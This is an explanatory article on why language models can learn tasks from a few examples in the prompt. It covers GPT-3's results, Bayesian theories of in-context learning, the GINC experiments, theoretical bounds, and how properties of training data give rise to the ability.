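# Why Language Models Can Learn New Tasks from a Few Examples, and Where That Ability Ends

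## What is few-shot learning, and why is it surprising in a text predictor?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Few-shot learning is its ability to perform a task after a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, the text the user supplies. It is a form of in-context learning, in which the model adapts its predictions to information in the prompt while its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed. The ability became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3. Researchers still dispute how it works, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, treats the question as open.

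A few-shot prompt can be as short as this:

```
Give each person's nationality.
Charles Darwin was British
Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
Mark Twain was American
Marie Curie was
```

The first line is a task description, and the next three are demonstrations (worked input-output pairs). The last line is the query, which breaks off where the answer should come. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a shorter prompt of the same kind, with Albert Einstein and Gandhi as the two demonstrations and no description. It reports that GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". On its own, "Marie Curie was" could just as well lead to "born" or "a physicist", so the lines above it influence the prediction.

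The model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a score $u_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "Polish", "French", "a" and "born", with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. These scores convert to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. (The scores come from a worked example in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), which uses different words.) The program then picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

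### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

During training the model makes the same kind of prediction on existing text, where the next token on the page supplies the right answer. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.82 if the text continues with "Polish" and 2.53 if it continues with "born". The average over a text of $T$ predictions is the cross-entropy loss:

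$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $w_t$ for the token at position $t$. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce this number. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, was trained on 300 billion tokens. A model with only this training is called a base model. Post-training, the later stage that uses instructions, preferences or rewards, turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model.

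The older way to give a base model a new task is fine-tuning, which continues gradient descent on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, contrasts fine-tuning with three conditions that leave the weights unchanged. A zero-shot prompt contains a description of the task but no demonstrations. A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration. A few-shot prompt includes as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, whose context window (the longest input it accepts) held 2,048 tokens. "Zero-shot" here means zero demonstrations, whereas some earlier writers used the term for any method without gradient updates, even one with examples in the prompt.

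Language models learn in two ways, at different speeds. Brown and colleagues describe an outer loop, in which training slowly shapes the weights, and an inner loop, in which the model adapts to one sequence as it processes it. According to Jurafsky and Martin, only the context and the network's internal activity change in the inner loop. Nothing learned in the inner loop carries over to the next prompt, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares to a loss of long-term memory.

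Papers define "in-context learning" somewhat differently. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) formally defines it as predicting the right answer to a query given example pairs, so demonstrations are required. *Nested Learning* (2025) keeps the broader sense from the GPT-3 paper, in which a plain instruction also counts, and applies it to any kind of network. The broader sense is more useful here because a description and a set of examples can convey the same task.

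### The parts of a transformer

GPT-3, like most large language models, is a transformer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the design as a set of columns, one for each token of the input. Each column starts with a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and its position. The vector then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers; GPT-3 has 96. The network converts the final vector into the scores for the next token.

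Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream. At any point in the stack, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It does no processing of its own, and later layers can access earlier results only through it.

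A layer has two main parts. The feedforward part processes each token's vector separately. The attention part has several heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. Each head compares the current token's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of all tokens up to and including it, then uses a softmax to turn the match scores into weights. It takes a weighted sum of those tokens' "value" vectors, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream.

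In the prompt about Marie Curie, the prediction comes from the column above the final "was", which begins with little more than the fact that the token is "was". If Darwin's line affects the answer, attention heads must have carried information from that line to the last position, because no other part of the network moves information between columns. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, and therefore no attention heads. It can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so it would make the same prediction after every "was" in the prompt.

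### Why three examples do not fix a rule

The Darwin, Gandhi and Twain examples fit more than one rule. One is "give the nation the person was born into", and another is "give the nation the person belonged to at death". These rules give different answers for the fourth name, Curie, who was born Polish and died a French citizen. More names like Twain's would not help a learner choose between them, because every such name fits both rules. Einstein's name followed by "German" would help, because he was born German but died an American citizen, which contradicts the second rule. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs one, because the data always fit more than one rule.

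In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) built ambiguous prompts to test which of two possible rules GPT-3 would follow. In one prompt, 16 demonstrations labelled positive film reviews 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 items on which the rules disagree, such as praise for a restaurant. An unbiased learner would follow each rule half the time, but two versions of GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment. The versions differed on tasks with pairs of sentences, such as judging whether one follows from the other. The base model tended to rely on shallow features like shared words, while the instruction-tuned version relied on meaning. This suggests that further training can change the bias, although the two versions also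 differed in their original training text, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

In probability theory, the prior is the probability a learner gives each candidate rule before seeing any examples, and the posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. If the prior is 0.7 for nation of birth and 0.3 for nation at death, the posterior is the same after Darwin, Gandhi and Twain, because those examples are equally likely under both rules. The answer for Curie therefore depends on the prior. Adding Einstein as an example shifts nearly all the probability to nation of birth. These terms describe how a language model's predictions behave, and the model need not contain a table of rules and probabilities. How closely real models fit this description is an empirical question.

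The support of a distribution is the set of things to which it gives more than zero probability. A learner that updates in this way can't learn a rule outside the support of its prior, because examples only multiply the rule's probability, and zero times anything is zero. If a rule's prior probability is tiny but not zero, enough examples can raise it.

How fast the examples separate two candidates depends on how differently the candidates predict. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions $p$ and $q$ is

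$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is the average strength of the evidence for $p$ over $q$, per observation, when $p$ is the true source. Suppose the word after "was" is a nationality 90% of the time in a list of nationalities and 20% of the time in ordinary biographies. If the text is such a list, the word after each "was" gives an average of 1.15 units of evidence for the list (with natural logarithms). If the text is a biography, it gives an average of 1.36 units for the biography, so the measure is not symmetric. If $p$ can produce something to which $q$ gives zero probability, the divergence is infinite, because a single such observation rules $q$ out.

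### GPT-3 in 2020

People had tried prompting before GPT-3, without much success. Its predecessor GPT-2 managed 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions, with the task stated only in the input text. Brown and colleagues kept nearly the same design and made the model over a hundred times larger, on the guess that in-context learning would improve with size as prediction had. These are some of GPT-3's scores, in percent correct:

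| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Removing symbols inserted in a word | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

GPT-3's TriviaQA result beat those of fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores also tended to widen as models grew, which suggested that increasing a model's size improves its ability to learn from examples.

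The examples seem to contribute different things from row to row. In LAMBADA the answer is always one word, but a text predictor without examples has no indication of this, so it also assigns probability to longer continuations. Several fill-in-the-blank examples make the format clear. One example is apparently too few, and the score drops. Here the examples show the model what sort of answer is expected and teach it hardly anything about English.

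The symbol task looks more like real learning. The model has to turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession", and Brown and colleagues argue that it learns to do so from the prompt, since it mostly fails without examples and text like this is unlikely to occur in the training data. They could not confirm that claim about the training data. The failure without examples is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it might only mean that the instruction was unclear. Brown and colleagues left open whether few-shot learning acquires new tasks from scratch or recognises tasks already met in training. They suspected that this varies by task, with translation closer to recognition and word puzzles closer to learning from scratch. Examples do not always help, and GPT-3 still got almost no reversed words right with 100 demonstrations in the prompt.

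### Two reasons for surprise

The loss function measures only how well the model predicts the next token, with no term for learning from examples or following instructions. As a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab points out, earlier meta-learning models could already learn from examples without a change of weights, but researchers had trained them to do so. Nobody trained GPT-3 to do this. Jurafsky and Martin note that web text does contain some task-like material, such as lists of questions with answers and documents with their summaries, so the training was closer to tasks than the loss function alone would imply. That material is still very different from a request to strip punctuation out of words.

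Few-shot prompts are also put together differently from ordinary text. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a biography tends to go from a name to a nationality and then an occupation, while a few-shot prompt repeatedly jumps from a nationality to an unrelated name. Prompts built from news stories are even stranger. The Stanford post shows a sentence about an American football championship directly after one about a Finnish business's circulation revenue. Any long text is improbable, but these jumps are also unusual for training text. The loss is an average over that text, so contexts that almost never occur in it contribute almost nothing to the loss, and training puts very little direct pressure on what the model predicts after them. One would therefore expect poor predictions after few-shot prompts, but GPT-3 made good ones. Xie and colleagues propose that the demonstrations in a prompt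 share a hidden source, and that the evidence for this source within each demonstration can outweigh the noise from the jumps between them.

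## How does predicting text become inference about the process that produced it?

Someone writing a list of nationalities usually continues it to the end of the page, so each line is evidence about the next. Xie and colleagues assume this kind of coherence in their model of training data. Each document begins with the random draw of a latent task, the unstated rule or source behind a stretch of text (they call it a concept), and that task governs the whole document. If training text arises this way, a predictor with the lowest possible loss has to use the earlier text as evidence about the task.

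The reason lies in the loss function. At any position, the expected cross-entropy loss is the entropy of the true next-token distribution plus the KL divergence between that distribution and the model's. No choice of weights can change the entropy, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Write $t$ for a latent task and $y$ for the output after the prompt. Since the text could have come from any of the tasks, the true probability of $y$ contains a sum over all of them:

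$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{p(\text{prompt}, y)}{p(\text{prompt})} = \frac{\sum_t p(t)\, p(\text{prompt} \mid t)\, p(y \mid t, \text{prompt})}{p(\text{prompt})}$$

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a task is

$$p(t \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{p(t)\, p(\text{prompt} \mid t)}{p(\text{prompt})}$$

All three factors on the right already appear in the first equation. Substituting the posterior for them gives the posterior predictive:

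$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t p(y \mid t, \text{prompt})\; p(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

This is an average of the predictions each task would make, weighted by how probable each task is after the prompt. When text has hidden sources, the best next-token prediction is this average, so the derivation needs no separate assumption about learning from examples. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that the ability is a predictable result of ordinary pretraining, especially on "non-ergodic" data. In such data each sequence comes from one process and stays with it, so no single sequence, however long, has the statistics of the whole collection.

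A network can produce these averages without working through Bayes' rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls this amortised inference: training uses a lot of computation to find the inference rule once, and the network reuses it on every prompt. The drawback is that the network also inherits the assumptions in its training mixture.

### A worked example

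Let task A be a list of people's nationalities and task B ordinary biographical prose, with priors of 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose that a nationality follows "was" 80% of the time under A and 20% of the time under B, and that nothing else separates the two. Each demonstration with a nationality after "was" is then four times as likely under A. The update is easiest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p(A \mid \text{prompt})}{p(B \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(\text{demonstration}_i \mid A)}{p(\text{demonstration}_i \mid B)}$$

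The prior odds for task A are 1 to 9. One demonstration raises the odds to 4 to 9, a posterior probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

| Demonstrations | Odds of A to B | Posterior of A | Probability that a nationality comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 : 9 | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 16 : 9 | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 64 : 9 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 256 : 9 | 97% | 78% |

The last column is the posterior predictive. It levels off at 80% because further examples remove the doubt about which task it is but not the randomness within the task. If A's prior were one in a million, A would need ten demonstrations to become more probable than B, and if its prior were zero, no number of demonstrations would raise its probability above zero.

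The product in the formula requires the demonstrations to be independent once the task is known. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) makes the same assumption and adds separate factors for the instruction and the query, so a task description shifts the odds the same way a demonstration does.

### When the prompt does not look like a document

The example assumes that a prompt resembles training text, but few-shot prompts don't. Most of Xie and colleagues' mathematics deals with this mismatch.

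"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" uses documents generated by hidden Markov models, which are chains of unobserved states. At each step, the chain moves to a new state with probabilities from a transition matrix, and the new state emits a token. In a biography, the states might run from name to nationality to occupation. A concept is one transition matrix, and the training data is a mixture because different documents follow different matrices.

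A prompt in this setting has $n$ examples of $k$ tokens each. The last token of each example is its output. All the examples follow one concept, $\theta^*$, but each starts from a newly drawn state, and a delimiter such as a line break separates consecutive examples. Only the transitions between examples would be unusual in the training data.

Delimiters make the problem manageable. Only certain hidden states emit the delimiter, and they emit nothing else, so a delimiter shows that the chain has reached one of those states. This weakens the dependence between neighbouring examples enough that the prompt's likelihood splits approximately into one factor per example, with a bounded error for each. The theory also assumes that no concept makes delimiters much more likely than another does. Otherwise the delimiters themselves would be evidence about the concept, possibly favouring the wrong one.

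Now take a rival concept $\theta$. Its likelihood relative to that of $\theta^*$ is $\exp(n \cdot r_n(\theta))$, where $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If $r_n$ settles at a negative number, the rival's share of the posterior shrinks to nothing as $n$ grows. Xie and colleagues show that this happens under what they call the distinguishability condition:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

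The left side is the average evidence against $\theta$ in one example, summed over its tokens. The right side bounds the error from the delimiter and from starting an example in an unusual state.

Suppose each token supplies 0.5 units of evidence and the two errors add up to 2 units. Three-token examples supply only 1.5 units, so they fail the condition, while five-token examples supply 2.5 and meet it. Longer examples would secure the guarantee because the evidence grows with length and the error doesn't. Adding more three-token examples wouldn't help, since each one brings its own error.

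If the condition holds for every rival, the model's most probable output converges to the best possible answer as the number of examples goes to infinity. Xie and colleagues prove that if some rivals are too close to $\theta^*$ to rule out, then under further conditions the remaining excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$. Concepts that are hard to tell apart also predict similar outputs, so confusing them adds little error.

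One consequence is that the text of the inputs is also evidence, not just their pairing with outputs. Xie and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 with short passages from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. Accuracy was 69.8% with five short examples in the prompt and 70.7% with five examples about twice as long, even though the longer ones matched the test passages less well. Repeating the five short examples to match the length of the longer ones gave 69.6%, and using ten different short examples gave 71.4%. These results fit the theory, but the 0.9-point gain from longer examples is weak support for it.

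### The GINC experiments

The theorem assumes an ideal model that fits its training distribution perfectly. To test whether trained networks behave similarly, Xie and colleagues made a small artificial language called GINC. Each hidden state pairs one of 10 entities (analogous to Einstein) with one of 10 properties (analogous to nationality), and a lookup table gives the token for each pair. The entity usually stays the same from one token to the next, while the property keeps changing. GINC has five concepts, which differ only in how properties follow one another.

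The researchers generated 1,000 documents from these concepts, about 10 million tokens in all. They trained transformers of GPT-2's design, and also an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The test prompts contained 0 to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens, with 2,500 prompts for each combination. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, as the theory predicts. These are the results for 64 examples of 10 tokens, averaged over five training runs:

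| Model | Weights | Validation loss, 50-token vocabulary | Accuracy, 50 tokens | Accuracy, 100 tokens | Accuracy, 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

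A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because each token reveals more about the hidden state that emitted it. The LSTM had the fewest weights and did best throughout, so attention is not necessary for this kind of in-context learning. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM benefits from its similarity to a hidden Markov model, which means its inductive bias may happen to suit this data.

They also point out that the 16-layer transformer beat the 12-layer one on the 50-token vocabulary despite having the same validation loss, and infer that size can help in ways the loss doesn't capture. The evidence for that is thin, because the two models' error margins overlap and the difference disappears with 150 tokens. Still, the LSTM beat transformers with equal or slightly lower loss, so models with similar average loss can differ a lot on prompts, which don't appear in the training data.

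Three further experiments used the 4-layer transformer and 50 tokens but removed parts of the set-up. In the first, the training data contained a single concept, so there was nothing to infer, and extra examples made no difference to accuracy. In the second, transitions were random, and the model still failed to learn in context even though it saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens during training. In-context learning therefore needs documents with a consistent hidden source, not just broad exposure to token pairs. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025) repeated this experiment with a similar 4-layer model and got the same failure. In the third, the prompts came from five concepts absent from the training data, and in-context learning failed again.

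Adding examples sometimes makes a model perform worse. In a version of GINC with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, the model did worse with a few examples than with none, then recovered as the number increased. GPT-3's LAMBADA score showed the same pattern. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unusual structure of a prompt lowers accuracy at first, until the examples provide enough evidence to outweigh it.

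Accuracy also depended on the order of the examples. In ten sets of four examples, each tested in all 24 orders, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points within a set. Order can't matter in the worked example above, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Examples in GINC are not fully independent under the training distribution, so even an ideal predictor could be somewhat sensitive to their order. The experiment does not establish how much of the variation comes from this dependence and how much from the network's error.

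### How many examples are enough?

A guarantee that requires infinitely many examples is of limited use for a prompt with ten. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) derives a finite number of examples that is sufficient, for mixtures of tasks in general and not only hidden Markov models. It uses the "probably approximately correct" framework, in which a learner succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest achievable. The result also allows the language model to be slightly wrong about the training distribution.

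They make three main assumptions about the text. Given the task, whatever precedes a line break is nearly independent of whatever follows it, and a constant $c_1$ measures how nearly (it is 1 for complete independence). Every token has a probability above some $c_2 > 0$ at every point under every task, so one odd transition can't rule out the right task. Every task has a prior of at least $c_3 > 0$. Let $\phi^*$ be the right task, $\phi$ a wrong one, and KL the divergence between them for one example. With high probability, once $n$ is large enough, the likelihoods of the prompt satisfy

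$$\frac{P_\phi(\text{prompt})}{P_{\phi^*}(\text{prompt})} < \exp\!\left(-\frac{n}{2}\left(\mathrm{KL} - 8\log\frac{1}{c_1 c_2}\right)\right)$$

The wrong task's relative likelihood therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, provided that KL exceeds the subtracted term. To bring the ratio below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n \;>\; \max\left\{\frac{16\,L^2 \log^2(1/c_2)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\mathrm{KL}^2},\;\; \frac{2\log(1/\epsilon)}{\mathrm{KL} - 8\log\frac{1}{c_1 c_2}}\right\}$$

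where $L$ is the length of an example in tokens. Extra confidence is cheap, because $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ enter only through logarithms. The same goes for rarity: if a task's prior falls by a factor of ten, the second expression grows by a fixed number of examples. Similar tasks are expensive to separate, since halving the divergence quadruples the first expression.

Wies and colleagues prove that these results hold even for prompts with randomly flipped labels. A wrong label lowers the right task's likelihood by only a limited amount, and the rest of the text can make up for it. They conclude that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than about learning it. The prompt changes the weights in the average over tasks, and the rule that connects inputs to outputs comes from pretraining. Mao, Liu and colleagues make the same distinction in *A Survey to Recent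 Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024). They call selecting a known rule "skill recognition" and acquiring a new one "skill learning", and they count both Xie's theory and Wies's as accounts of recognition.

However, the assumptions already supply much of this conclusion. The bound requires a divergence above $8\log\frac{1}{c_1 c_2}$. With a vocabulary of just 50 tokens, $c_2$ can't exceed 1/50, so each example must supply more than 31 units of evidence, whereas the nationality lists and biographies in the earlier KL example differed by little more than one unit per observation. Two tasks with identical inputs and different one-token labels can differ by at most $\log(1/c_2)$, which is always below the threshold. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a choice such as nation of birth versus nation at death, where the names are the same and only the answers distinguish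 the tasks. It applies to tasks that can largely be identified from the rest of the text, where it is unsurprising that wrong labels do little harm.

### Limited training and short prompts

A real model has trained on a finite number of tasks, and its prompt may be short. More recent theories treat these as separate sources of error. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study tasks with numerical answers. Each prompt in their setting comes from a family of functions, such as straight lines or a type of curve. A random draw picks the family, a second draw picks one function from it, and the prompt lists noisy input-output pairs from that function. The ideal prediction is the posterior mean, the average of what all the candidate functions predict, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For any model, the expected squared error splits exactly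 into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}$$

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the ideal predictor's. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor. Better training can shrink the gap, but reducing the variance requires a more informative prompt.

For the gap, Wakayama and Suzuki analyse a simplified transformer whose attention gives every example equal weight. Suppose it trains on $T$ tasks with $N$ examples each. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its expected gap is at most of the order

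$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{TN} + \frac{1}{T}$$

Here $m$ is the number of features the network learns, $d$ is the dimension of an example, and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the ideal prediction varies with the prompt. The $1/T$ term does not shrink as each task gets more examples, so in this bound more data on old tasks can't fully replace new tasks. In experiments with a standard GPT-2 design, a formula that combined $T$ and $N$ in this way explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas with only one of the two explained 3% or less.

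The posterior variance also has two components. One comes from uncertainty about which family the function belongs to, and it falls exponentially as examples accumulate. The other is the error that the best method would still make on the hardest function in the right family, even if it knew the family in advance. In the experiments, which mixed linear and non-linear functions, about three examples were often enough to identify the family. After that, the transformer was close to an ideal predictor that knew the family from the start.

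This makes the contrast between identifying and learning less sharp. After three examples the model may have settled on straight lines, but it still has to estimate the slope, which most people would call learning. Wakayama and Suzuki conclude that benchmarks with few examples mainly test whether a model recognises the type of task, while longer prompts also test learning within the type. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a related result for training mixtures of easy and hard tasks. Their transformer uses the prompt to adapt to a new task's difficulty and learns at the best possible rate for that difficulty, even if the distribution of test tasks differs moderately from that of the training tasks.

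All these results concern models that predict from left to right. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, add masked models such as BERT, which learn by filling in blanks with the help of the text on both sides. With $n$ examples in the prompt, they bound the excess error of both kinds of model by a quantity of the order

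$$T^{-1/s} + N^{-1/d} + n^{-1/d} + N^{-1}$$

where $s$ measures the complexity of the collection of tasks and $d$ counts input and output dimensions together. No amount of pretraining reduces the $n$ term. If the training budget $TN$ is fixed, the best split puts more of it into new tasks as $s$ increases, and more into examples per task as $d$ increases.

This upper bound is very loose. For functions with 20 inputs and one output, $d$ is 21, and halving the $n$ term would take about two million times as many examples. Yet in Liu and colleagues' experiments on linear functions with 20 inputs, a masked model and a GPT-2-style model both came close to least squares, the standard statistical method, once the prompt had more than 20 examples. They also performed similarly on decision trees and small neural networks. Together with the LSTM result, this suggests that in-context learning depends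 less on the architecture or the direction of prediction than on training data in which inferring a hidden task helps to predict the missing piece.

### The task must be in the family

All the guarantees that a prompt will identify the right task depend on that task having nonzero prior probability. Xie and colleagues assume that the prompt's concept belongs to the family of concepts that generated the training documents. Wies and colleagues require every prompted task to be a component of the training mixture. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that the posterior concentrates on the true task as examples increase, at a speed that depends on the training distribution, but only if the task's prior probability is above zero. When this assumption is false, one would expect failures like the one on new concepts in GINC.

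The assumption leaves room for new tasks, because a family can contain far more tasks than a model has trained on. Almost every test function in Wakayama and Suzuki's experiments was new to the model, but it came from a family the model knew. A task just outside the family need not cause large errors either. Liu and colleagues prove that if the test tasks come from a different distribution than the training tasks, their bound grows only in proportion to the distance between the two distributions, as long as the model's predictions change smoothly with the prompt. Xie and colleagues suggest that the family could also be extended if a model learned general operations, such as copying or reordering, and applied them to content it had never seen them used on. Wies and colleagues leave new tasks as an open question.

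The researchers knew exactly which concepts were in the GINC training data because they had put them there. Nobody has a full list of the concepts in web text, so when GPT-3 succeeds at an unusual task, it is hard to tell whether the task matches a concept from its training data.

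## What in ordinary text trains a model to learn from examples?

Xie and colleagues used GINC to show that documents with a consistent hidden source can train in-context learning, but they built that consistency into the data. Ordinary text has to supply it in some other way. Looking for a pattern earlier in a document lowers the loss only if the earlier text helps to predict the next token and the weights don't already supply the answer. After "the capital of France is", a trained model can predict "Paris" without the rest of the page. It can't predict the surname of a minor character in a novel from general knowledge, but once the name has appeared it will probably appear again soon, so using the earlier pages lowers the loss.

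### Bursts, rare items and shifting meanings

The first controlled tests of this idea used images. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images followed by a ninth, whose label the model had to predict. The images were handwritten characters from 1,623 classes, and each class kept the same label throughout training. A model could therefore memorise the labels in its weights or, if the ninth character had already appeared in the sequence, copy its label from there. The test used characters that were new to the model, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random in each sequence, so the model could learn the correct label only from the context.

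In some training sequences, called "bursty", the ninth character's class had appeared three times among the first eight images. As the share of bursty sequences rose, the models did better on new characters and worse at recalling labels from their weights. Three other changes had the same effect: raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer; giving a class several possible labels, with only one used per sequence; and using different people's drawings of a character instead of a single image. All four changes make the context more useful relative to memorising. Natural language has similar properties, since topics come in bursts, most words are rare, and a word like "bank" can change its meaning between documents but seldom within one.

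Language models do both kinds of learning. Chan and colleagues trained a model that memorised common classes and used the context for new ones when class frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1. At that exponent, the second most common class is about half as frequent as the first, the third about a third as frequent, and so on. Many natural languages have roughly this skew. LSTMs with the same number of weights failed to learn in context on this data, but an LSTM did best on GINC, so the effect of the architecture seems to depend on the data.

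*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that burstiness helps by bringing matching items closer together. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied the share of web-text passages in which some pair of neighbouring tokens occurs more than once. They tracked induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the predicted probability of whatever followed it. More repetition produced stronger heads, and none formed when only 30% of passages had a repeated pair.

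These experiments change the training data directly, so they are causal evidence about copying. But a model can't get "Polish" by copying from the prompt about Marie Curie, because the word isn't in it.

### Phrases that share a template

In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in the same context window that follow the same distribution. Exact repetitions are a special case, but the phrases don't have to match word for word. In one medical passage, "mortality rates again in 2015" precedes "Infant mortality in 2013". Both phrases mention mortality and end in a year, much like two demonstrations of one task.

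To find such pairs automatically, the researchers reasoned that if two phrases come from the same distribution, training on one should improve prediction of the other. They took a small pretrained GPT-2, made one step of gradient descent on the earlier phrase and measured the effect on the last token of the later phrase:

$$\alpha = \log p_{w'}(x \mid c) - \log p_w(x \mid c)$$

Here $x$ is that last token, $c$ is the rest of the later phrase, and $w$ and $w'$ are the weights before and after the step. If the probability of "2013" rises from 2% to 3%, for example, $\alpha$ is 0.41. Testing every pair separately would have taken too long, so they updated the model on 128 earlier phrases at a time. These scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the exact ones.

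In the highest-scoring pairs, the researchers replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random token. They then continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on the altered text. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the input, with 64 to 128 demonstrations in the prompt. Test scores are given in percentage points above random guessing.

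| Tokens replaced with noise | Average relative fall in score, four models | Score of the 744-million-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.6 |
| Same number at random positions | 1.5% | 42.6 |
| Tokens that depend on distant text, outside parallel structures | 17.5% | 37.6 |
| Parallel structures other than repetitions | 37.9% | 28.6 |
| All parallel structures | 51.1% | 24.3 |

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the score fell by 37.9% even when the repetitions stayed in. In that condition, accuracy on the copying task fell by 81.8%, which suggests that training on one kind of pattern helps with others. The models got worse at using examples in the prompt but kept their knowledge of the tasks. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, the largest model reached 62.4% if its training text had noise in the parallel structures and 62.1% if the noise was at random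 positions.

This is causal evidence, but besides removing practice, the intervention wrongly taught the models that templates are unreliable by ending familiar ones with random tokens. That may explain some of the drop. All four models had also learned from clean text first, so the experiment is better evidence about what sustains in-context learning than about what creates it.

### Learning without a reward for copying

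A gentler method leaves the text intact and changes only which tokens count toward the training loss. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion weights from scratch on 41.7 billion tokens. Their HAPAX version excludes a token from the loss if it followed the same preceding token earlier in the context window. This excluded 31.7% of tokens. The HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than a standard model at continuing a repeated random sequence. Excluding the same number of tokens at random positions had almost no effect on this accuracy.

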